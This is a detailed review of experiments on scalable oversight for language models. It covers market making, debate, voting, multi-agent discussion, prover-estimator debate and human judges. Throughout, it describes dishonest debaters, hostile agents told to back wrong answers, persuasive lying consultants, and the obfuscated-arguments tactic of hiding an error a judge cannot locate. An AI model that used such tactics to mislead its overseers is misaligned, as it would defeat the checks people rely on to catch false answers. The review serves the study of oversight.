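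*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared multi-agent discussion with majority voting. Three copies of a model discussed each question over three rounds. In the control, one model answered nine times independently and the majority answer was used. Averaged over 23 small models, accuracy on general academic questions was 69.9% for a single answer, 76.5% after discussion and 76.8% with the vote. On commonsense questions, the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Without the vote for comparison, discussion would have seemed to add about six points on each test.

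Reconsidering an answer can also raise accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer over three rounds and then vote. Between rounds, each copy read the others' reasoning in one version, only its own previous answer in another, and reasoning about unrelated problems in a third. With Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic problems, a single answer was right 25.6% of the time. Accuracy was 58.8% with discussion, 61.0% when the copies revised alone, and 63.2% with the unrelated reasoning. All three versions included the vote, so revision doesn't account for the whole improvement, but reading relevant arguments produced no measurable gain over the other two versions.

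Neither study tested market making, and extra answers don't help every model. Most of the GPT and Llama models that Gho and colleagues tested barely improved, though they also answered repeatedly. But without a control, no one can say whether Qwen's gains came from the trader's arguments. A suitable control would give the market maker the same number of turns but replace each argument with a request to reconsider or an irrelevant sentence. Averaging the probabilities from an equal number of independent first answers would show the effect of repetition alone.

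### The missing debate results

Gho and colleagues discuss the comparison with debate in a few lines. They say that market making "consistently" reached higher absolute accuracy than debate, by up to 8%. They add in their conclusion that debate had higher relative gains in some configurations, though market making's combined accuracy was equal or better.

Neither the original version nor the February 2026 revision describes the debate setup, including which models argued, who judged, how many rounds there were, and whether the judge was weaker than the debaters. There is no table of debate results and no figure for any single model. The reference to win-lose outcomes suggests that a judge was involved, but this isn't certain, because in a later market experiment some of the same researchers used the word "debate" for discussion without a judge.

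The abstract for their conference presentation makes the stronger claim that market-based coordination beats debate or majority voting "often by more than 10%". The paper reports no majority-vote results, and the abstract describes the tasks as factual reasoning, estimation and multi-step analysis, which only partly match the paper's five test sets. "Up to 8%" and "often by more than 10%" could describe the same result if the first counts percentage points and the second counts proportional improvement. For example, a rise from 70% to 78% accuracy is 8 points, or 11% of the starting figure. The two figures could also come from different experiments.

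These omissions matter because small procedural details can change which method wins. Ferreira and colleagues found that some of their discussion transcripts had grown too long for the models to read in full. Before they corrected this, discussion trailed independent voting by 1.8 points, and afterward the two were level. They also warn that software that extracts the first answer in a response can mistake an answer the model was only quoting for the model's own. Errors like these can favor either method, and readers can check for them only if the procedure is public.

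### Higher accuracy with a smaller gain

Market making can finish with higher accuracy even though debate improves more. The figures in this table are invented to show how:

| | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | 70% | 76% | 6 points | 20% |
| Debate | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 25% |

Market making ends at 76% accuracy, 6 points ahead of debate, but it started 10 points ahead, so debate gained 4 points more. The final accuracy favors market making for someone choosing a finished system. The larger gain favors debate for a researcher studying which exchange of arguments helps more.

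Wherever market making finished ahead but debate gained more, market making must have been more accurate before any argument began. The debates may have used a weaker judge, or the market maker's prompt, which asks for reasoning before a probability, may have produced better first answers than the debate prompt. Alternatively, debate may have finished ahead in some configurations and fallen behind only when Gho and colleagues combined the results, though this fits poorly with their word "consistently".

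Comparing gains is also unfair when the methods start at different accuracies. A method that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, and its remaining errors may be the hardest to fix. A fair comparison would use the same model, prompt and questions for the starting answer in both methods, then report both accuracies.

### An explanation without a test

Even if the 8% advantage were fully documented, it would not prove that market making does better because it keeps partial information. Scoring by accuracy converts the final price to a yes or no, so any benefit of keeping a probability must have arisen earlier, during the exchange.

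That is possible. Suppose a market maker puts the probability of "yes" at 0.55, then reads a modest argument for "no." If it has kept the 0.55, it may move to 0.45 and change its answer, but if it has kept only the "yes," it may treat the question as settled and dismiss the argument. However, the market maker also writes out its reasoning, which can express doubt, so a version limited to "yes" and "no" might keep much of the same evidence.

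An experimenter could test whether probabilities preserve useful evidence by running market making and debate in two versions each, one with a probability after every argument and one with only a yes or no, keeping the models and the number of turns the same. If probabilities do preserve useful evidence, they should help in both methods. If market making is more accurate regardless of how the model reports its belief, something else explains the advantage, perhaps that the trader is free to argue either side. Gho and colleagues changed the whole procedure at once, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also had a probability for every judgment and could have scored those probabilities directly, without running another exchange.

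### A score that uses the judge's probability

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that would keep this information. They object to using judge accuracy because it can reward a method that provides no oversight. In their example, a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would also score above 90%, even though it would accept any wrong answer from a dishonest model.

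Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the method twice on each question, assigning the model the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other:

agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

Here p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model argues for that. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For a judge who believes whatever the model argues, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

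When identical debaters speak simultaneously in a debate, both runs produce the same transcript, so p_false is 1 − p_true. The difference ln p_true − ln p_false is 0.41 if the judge finishes at 0.60 for the truth and 2.94 if the judge finishes at 0.95.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer a Brier version in practice because it avoids infinite scores. Their formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with calculators. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after reading one argument from one side. Consultancy, where the judge could also question the model, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, which means the judge gave false answers almost as much probability as true ones. The experiment was small, and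 it assumed that models told to lie behave like models that lie without being told to.

Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both copies of the model acted in good faith and didn't test a deceptive trader. Higher accuracy with cooperative models doesn't show that market making would make lying unprofitable.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues listed market making among the proposals for scalable oversight but did not test it. Their measure could be extended to market making by comparing the market maker's reward for favoring the truth with its reward for favoring a falsehood. Suppose the market maker can give the true answer a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and h is the judge's final probability for that answer. Under Hubinger's log score, choosing 0.9 earns (2h − 1) · log 9 more than choosing 0.1. This difference is 0.44 when the judge ends at 0.60 and 1.98 when the judge ends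 at 0.95, and it is negative if the judge ends up favoring the falsehood. Calculating the difference would require a judge whose final belief is used to score the market maker's prediction, which the 2025 experiment didn't have.

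## Later tests of markets and voting against discussion among models

In June 2026, Begin and colleagues, including Gho and Muppavarapu from the 2025 paper, published side-by-side figures of the kind the earlier paper had left out, but for different methods. The market now used LMSR and paid out on the true answer, and the "debate" was multi-agent discussion. Two experiments from May 2026 compare such discussion with voting and averaging. All three studies test ways of pooling answers, so they don't show whether a judge's win-lose verdict discards evidence.

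### Ten agents trading or talking

Begin and colleagues used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each TruthfulQA question offered one correct and one incorrect answer. In the market, the agents traded one at a time for three rounds. On its turn, an agent saw the prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence, and a program placed the bet. Each agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses through 50 questions. In the discussion, every agent answered with brief reasons, read the others' responses and answered again. Honest agents were instructed to find the correct answer, while hostile ones were instructed to identify it and back the incorrect one.

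The table gives accuracy with 95% intervals. The last column combines the two margins, treating the errors in the two methods as independent.

| Honest agents out of ten | Market | Discussion | Market minus discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 5.7 |
| 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | −8.1 ± 8.2 |
| 2 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 | 8.8 ± 11.6 |
| 1 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 | 15.6 ± 7.3 |

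The only clear difference is the market's lead with one honest agent. Discussion's lead with nine honest agents is borderline, because the intervals come from only five market trials and three discussion trials.

One agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. By that measure, discussion among mostly honest agents was slightly more accurate than a single agent, but the single-agent figure isn't stable. In a separate test of self-revision, one agent's first answers were right 76.4% of the time, and three rounds of revision lowered that to 67.2%. The gap between 70.2% and 76.4% is about as large as the gap between the market and discussion in the first row.

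Begin and colleagues say discussion collapses under a hostile majority because misleading arguments spread faster than other agents can correct them. Vote counting alone could also explain the collapse, because discussion of this kind usually ends in a majority vote (*Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, 2025). If nine hostile agents each identified the truth 70% of the time and voted against it, the majority would be right at most about 30% of the time without any discussion. The observed 44.0% is higher. A vote on the agents' first answers would show how much the arguments contributed, but Begin and colleagues don't report one.

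The market also had an advantage over discussion because it paid out on the true answer after each question. Agents who kept backing wrong answers lost money and had less to bet on later questions. A developer can't supply that feedback when nobody knows the right answers, which is the situation that debate and market making are meant for.

### Why ten copies add so little

Pooling answers helps when the participants make different mistakes. To measure how much the mistakes overlapped, Begin and colleagues recorded which of the 50 questions each agent got wrong and calculated the correlation between each pair's errors. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that they always fail together. Pairs of honest agents averaged 0.70. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions, a correlation of 0.70 means that both are wrong on 23.7% of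 them, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 79% of the time.

A formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

In this formula, N is the number of agents and r is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging N independent errors divides their variance by N, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the result can't exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4. When Begin and colleagues ran markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%.

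Their conclusion that the ten-agent market did worse than a single agent is stronger than their results support. Their text attributes the 67.6% to a market of honest agents, but their table lists it for nine honest agents and one hostile one. For ten honest agents, they report 68.0% in one experiment and 70.4% in another. Both margins of error include the single agent's 70.2%, so the ten agents did about as well as one.

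With copies of one model, the correlation is easy to explain: they share the same misconceptions, which voting can't correct.

Different models share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested replacing one debate judge with several, which would face the same limit if the judges were similar models.

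### Preference training and mixed teams

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to DPO, the preference training that Arnesen and colleagues used for their debaters. They compared published versions of the same models before and after DPO. In the Tulu 3 family from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8B model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70B model. In a pair of models from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54.3% of the time, and a model that is nearly guessing makes scattered errors. They attribute the increase to preference training concentrating a model's output on answers that people preferred or reward models scored highly, so its copies repeat one another.

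Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also makes the answers more varied. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly changed accuracy. Even at 1.0, ten agents were equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

A higher correlation can still be worth accepting if each model becomes more accurate. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by three language models, derives the accuracy of a three-way majority vote when each voter is right with probability p and their errors have correlation r:

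majority accuracy = p(p + (1 − p)r)(3 − r − 2p(1 − r))/(1 + r)

The formula assumes that all three voters are equally accurate and that their shared chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Before DPO, the 70B Tulu model was right 67.9% of the time, and the formula gives 69.4% for three copies voting. After DPO, a single copy was right 78.1% of the time. In this case DPO made pooling less useful, but it improved accuracy far more than a vote among the earlier copies would have.

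Mixing model families lowers the correlation. Across four families of similar size, it averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues estimate that a mixed group of ten is worth about 2.2 independent agents. That estimate uses 0.40 for every pair, but in a team of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model. Averaging over all the pairs gives about 1.9 independent agents. They don't report how accurate a mixed market was, so they have shown only that mixing makes the errors less alike. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error.

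### Traders who are always confident

The agents in this market stated confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 whether or not they were likely to be right. The program bet a share of each agent's money equal to the agent's confidence minus the price of its chosen answer. At the opening price of 0.50, an agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.95 would bet $45 and raise the price to 0.68. If the next agent had the same money and confidence and chose the same answer, it would bet $27 and raise the price to 0.76. Because almost all the agents were equally confident, the price mostly reflected how many agents backed each answer and how much money they had.

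The betting rule also discarded partial evidence. Suppose an agent thinks an answer priced at 0.80 is 60% likely. The LMSR would reward the agent for lowering the price to 0.60, but the program placed no bet because the agent's confidence was below the price. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a heuristic and not the best strategy for an LMSR. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether prices preserve evidence that verdicts lose, because the agents expressed little doubt and the rule discarded some of the doubt they did express.

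When hostile agents skipped any bet where the true answer's price was above 0.65, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% with two honest agents and from 58.4% to 75.2% with one. The hostile agents skipped about 45% of their bets. Begin and colleagues see this as a natural defense, because the LMSR makes it increasingly expensive to overturn a confident price. They call the improvement an upper bound, since overconfident agents place unusually large bets.

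A more basic problem with this defense is that the program applying the rule knew the true answer, while a real hostile trader would have only its own guess. Hostile agents also had instructions to back the wrong answer, and the rule stopped them mainly when the market was right. With the threshold at 0.40, below the opening price, hostile agents skipped 87% of their bets, and accuracy was 72.8% with two honest agents and 75.2% with one. Keeping hostile agents almost entirely out of the market worked about as well as the supposed deterrent.

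Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, set stakes without relying on stated confidence. Each model submits a probability and a wager, and its payout is:

wager × (own score − others' score − c × wager)

The scores come from a proper scoring rule, and c is a constant that discourages large wagers. A model's best wager is its expected advantage over the others divided by 2c, or zero if that advantage is negative. A small network attached to each model learns from past payouts how much to wager. Weighting predictions by these wagers matched methods that train on every model's internal activations. Luo and colleagues didn't test discussion, and the payouts again require known answers.

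### Three models settling Kalshi questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) compared voting with discussion on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange. Three models read the same web sources and decided whether an event had happened, rather than forecasting it. Someone has to make this decision before a market can pay out. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model named as GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables.

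The best single model was right 82.42% of the time. A majority vote of independent answers reached 82.93%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.43%. Discussion, in which each model read the others' reasoning and answered again before a majority vote, reached only 76.11%.

The confidences therefore added half a percentage point. The two votes differed in accuracy on eight questions. The weighted vote was right on seven and the simple majority on one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). If the weights were the stated confidences themselves, the weighted vote had little room to differ from the simple majority. A lone dissenter with a confidence of 0.95 would lose to two hesitant models at 0.60 each, because their weights total 1.20. Adding log-odds instead would reverse the result, as in the earlier example of three judges. The gain may have been small more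 because of this way of weighting than because the confidences contained little information.

The confidences were much more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When all three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right on 97.87% of 563 questions. When they agreed with less confidence, they were right on 75.42% of 415 questions. Someone who saw only three matching verdicts couldn't tell these groups apart. Confidence didn't help when the models disagreed. The majority was then right 56.52% of the time when average confidence was high and 58.18% when it was low.

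Voting gained so little because the models tended to make the same errors. Kota measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.69 in their errors. If the errors were independent, three models that are each right 82% of the time would reach about 91% by majority vote. With the average correlation of 0.60, the formula from *Unanimously Bullish* gives 82.9%, which matches the observed result.

Kota blames discussion's low score on confidently wrong models persuading correct ones. The counts of changed answers don't support this. Of 3,567 individual answers, the models revised only 88 after reading one another, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Subtracting each model's net change from its final accuracy gives the accuracy of its first answers, before it had read anyone else's:

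| Model | Answering independently | First answer before discussion | Final answer after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | 75.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.2% | 76.2% | 76.4% |

Nearly all of the gap existed before the discussion began. Kota describes the first round as identical to independent answering, but the prompts in the appendix differ. The discussion prompt includes instructions to give detailed reasoning and use only the evidence supplied. Whether or not this difference caused the gap, the experiment can't show that discussion made the answers worse.

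The nearly equal numbers of good and bad revisions fit a theory in *Debate or Vote* (2025), which models discussion as a martingale. In this model, an agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in any round but stays the same on average, so any gain comes from the final vote. Kota's prompt also discouraged revision by telling models to change an answer only if they found a specific error in their own analysis. Discussion may change few answers even without such an instruction. In Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models discussing opinion questions ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of cases.

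### Averaging forecasts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, scored the probabilities themselves. They had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, that resolved after the model's training data ended. The model could see the human market's earlier prices but couldn't search the web.

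| Method | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three independent forecasts | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Three agents critiquing and revising | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Three agents revising toward agreement | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| Human market price | 0.152 | Not applicable |

Copying the market price would have beaten all three methods. None of the differences between the AI methods was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take around 2,000 questions to confirm a gap as small as the one between averaging and critique.

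The Brier score can be split into calibration error and resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Averaging and critique had the same calibration error, 0.020, but resolution was 0.110 for averaging and 0.100 for critique. If that difference is real, discussion lost information that the separate forecasts contained. On one question about the price of oil, where the correct answer was yes, the independent forecasts averaged 0.58, close to the prediction market's price. The agents that critiqued one another ended at 0.12, and those that revised toward agreement ended at 0.15.

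### When each trader knows something different

In the comparisons of markets or voting with discussion, all the agents saw the same question and evidence. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that discussion in such settings mainly reweights or revises answers the agents could already produce. Markets are more useful when each participant holds different information. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this case with three AI traders in an LMSR market.

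In one version, each trader privately learns whether sales passed a target in one of three countries, and a company makes its profit goal only if sales passed the target in all three. Each target has a 50% chance of being met. Suppose all three were met. The first trader knows only that its own country's target was met, so it should set the price of "yes" at 0.25. It would have set the price near 0 if that target had been missed. The second trader can therefore infer the first trader's information from the price, combine it with its own and raise the price to 0.50. The third can then raise it to 1.

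If the traders announced only which answer they thought more likely, the first would say "no" whether its target had been met or missed. The second would learn nothing from this and also say "no," as would the third, even though the answer is yes. Announcing probabilities instead reveals the correct answer. This illustrates the loss that Gho and colleagues suspected, although debaters can state their evidence openly instead of revealing it through prices, as the traders do.

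Actual models used the prices less well. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, mostly small or older ones. The median final price of the correct answer was 0.73 in the version with three sales targets and almost 1 in two easier versions. In the hardest version, where each trader knew the other two traders' facts but not its own, it was 0.50, no better than guessing. In April, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest, where prices near 0.50 replaced prices that had strongly favored the wrong answer.

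Galanis also let the traders post public comments in half of the market setups, but the comments made no significant difference to accuracy. In principle, traders who honestly shared their facts could have settled every question immediately, since the three facts together determine the answer. But a trader could profit from information that the others lacked, and the public comments were usually much shorter than the traders' private reasoning. Galanis didn't test discussion without a market, where agents would have had no financial reason to withhold what they knew.

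## Whether the probabilities are accurate enough to use

A probability preserves partial evidence only if it depends on that evidence. The agents in Begin and colleagues' market stated a confidence of at least 0.9 whether or not they were likely to be right, so recording their confidence preserved very little of the evidence. Debaters and judges could have the same problem, either because they don't know how likely an answer is to be right or because they know but have a reason to exaggerate.

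### An error that nobody can locate

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which assumes that the honest debater can find the lie. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which this assumption fails. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard parts, so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can tell which.

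Suppose the debate is about whether a certain number is prime, and the number is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If it must choose one to challenge, and all ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, it chooses a true claim nine times out of ten.

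The honest debater has partial evidence, because it knows there is an error but not where. Having to deny one specific claim wastes that evidence.

### Giving every part a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the opponent a different job. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities:

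1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes."
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover earns a reward if the new probabilities disagree with the earlier one in the direction it named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
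5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. At the last level, a human judges the claim, and this judgment takes the place of the new probabilities in step 4.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. With k levels still to go, the prover's reward is:

s(v − p)/ρ^k

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and s is 1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if it said p was too high, and 0 if it said p was about right. The protocol randomly draws a combination of true and false subclaims according to the estimator's probabilities, then sets v to 1 if that combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. At the last level, v is instead the human's judgment. The constant ρ is normally above 1, so the stakes rise at each level. The prover also gets a small opening bonus if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

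In the prime number example, the estimator can assign zero probability to the number being prime and treat exactly one of the ten ranges as containing a factor, with all ten equally likely. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten are true is still 0, so the prover earns nothing in step 4. Suppose a human could check whichever range the prover picks next. If the prover calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. It also misses the opening bonus it would have earned by answering truthfully.

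The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims, because separate probabilities could contradict its opening estimate of 0. If it gave each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9 and treated them as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The prover could then collect a reward by saying that the opening estimate was too low.

In this example, stating probabilities lets the estimator resist a false argument that it can't refute. The probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't predict whether they are too high or too low, even if they don't show where the factor is.

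### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward when a debate moves down d levels. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can limit the reward to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. So if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering nearly every question correctly.

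An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favorable studies. Even if the flaws always occur together, the chance of this is at most four times the chance that a given favorable study is flawed. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

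The ten empty ranges are less stable, because a factor in any one of them makes the conclusion false, so ρ is 10. Suppose the number is prime and the prover honestly says so. A dishonest estimator could give a probability of 0 for "prime" and 0.9 for each range. The estimate for "prime" is off by 1, but the estimate for each range is off by only 0.1. If the prover splits a range into ten again, the errors can shrink to 0.01, so each split makes it harder to show that the estimator was wrong.

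Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal. With three levels (d = 3), that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when it is 10. If the developer sets ρ too low for a correct argument, the protocol may reject it, which they consider the safer error. They suspect that mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, may need a different method from conclusions that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence.

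The guarantee's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find one. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

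### An attempt to train the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles, starting each from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human at the end, voting over several checks.

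They departed from the original rewards by training the estimator directly on the Brier score of its probabilities, using the commercial models' labels for the subclaims. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates, for up to 100 batches, and the prover after every fifth batch, so the prover had at most 20 updates. A penalty also discouraged the prover from moving far from the original model.

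Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The paper doesn't give the share of subclaims that were true, so a reader can't tell whether 60% is better than always giving the more common answer. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the 8-billion version took four days to train on 120 batches.

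In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it could read the passage. An estimator like this extracts little evidence, so it has little partial evidence to keep.

Guan and Hou also planned to compare this protocol with a matched debate in which a challenger picks a subclaim to attack and nobody states probabilities. That comparison would have tested fairly directly whether probabilities help, but the paper reports no result for it. The paper also doesn't report how often either method answered new questions correctly.

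Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behavior. They call the failure structural, not an artifact of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy labels among its likely causes. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it doesn't show whether the protocol solves the problem it was designed for.

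### People with strong beliefs

Results with human judges have been more promising. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, first alone and then again after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The study included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

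| Participants | Debate, accuracy before and after | Consultancy, accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger among people with mainstream views, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Consultancy did badly mainly because consultants who were assigned to argue for the wrong answer were persuasive. When these consultants argued against participants who had started with the right answer, the participants gave it up 51% of the time. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and put debate's lead at 4% to 10%.

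Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always saying 0.50 would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score. But giving every debate verdict a probability of 0.701, the judges' overall accuracy, would have scored 0.210, slightly better than the judges' own confidence, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment. After both debate and consultancy, judges were most overconfident when their ratings were above 80.

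Some of that error may come from the rating scale. A person choosing between "true" and "false" who reports a confidence of 30 presumably doesn't mean a 30% chance of being right, or they would have chosen the other answer. Participants who began with ratings of 40 or below were right 76.7% of the time after a debate. Using questions with known answers to convert ratings to probabilities might recover information that is lost when the raw ratings are read as percentages.

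### The same debates for people and models

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. Each person judged only one debate, and about half began with a false general belief about its topic, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist.

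The models needed a different setup because they already knew most of the answers. In some experiments, the researchers told a model to judge from the perspective of someone with a true or false general belief. The table compares people to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
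| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Claude, debate, no assigned belief | 85.3% | 79.0% | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Claude, debate, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude, debate, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% | 82.8 | 79.9 |

Among the 92 people who judged a debate, 19 changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who heard a consultant, 16 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, yet their confidence rose more than the debate judges' did. The two groups' final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. That difference could be due to chance, so the case for debate depends on how much its judges improved.

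People who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than participants overall. Across those who judged a debate alone and those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of answers given right after the debate were correct. Among the 27.6% of participants who reported a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right, so their average confidence was still at least 10 points too high.

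Confidence was less useful for spotting people who had started with a false belief. After the debate, those participants were right 44.4% of the time with an average confidence of 69.6, while the others were right 70.2% of the time with an average of 66.2. Group discussion after a debate didn't help, as average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Weighting people's votes by their confidence also added little. The researchers sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A simple majority was right in 45 groups, and the weighted vote was right in 47.

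Claude's confidence was reasonable when it had no assigned belief, about 6 points above its accuracy. When it had one, its confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy. After the debate, judges assigned true beliefs and judges assigned false ones differed by 85 points in accuracy but only 2.4 points in confidence, so weighting them by confidence would have treated them almost alike. This is partly because the model was instructed both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

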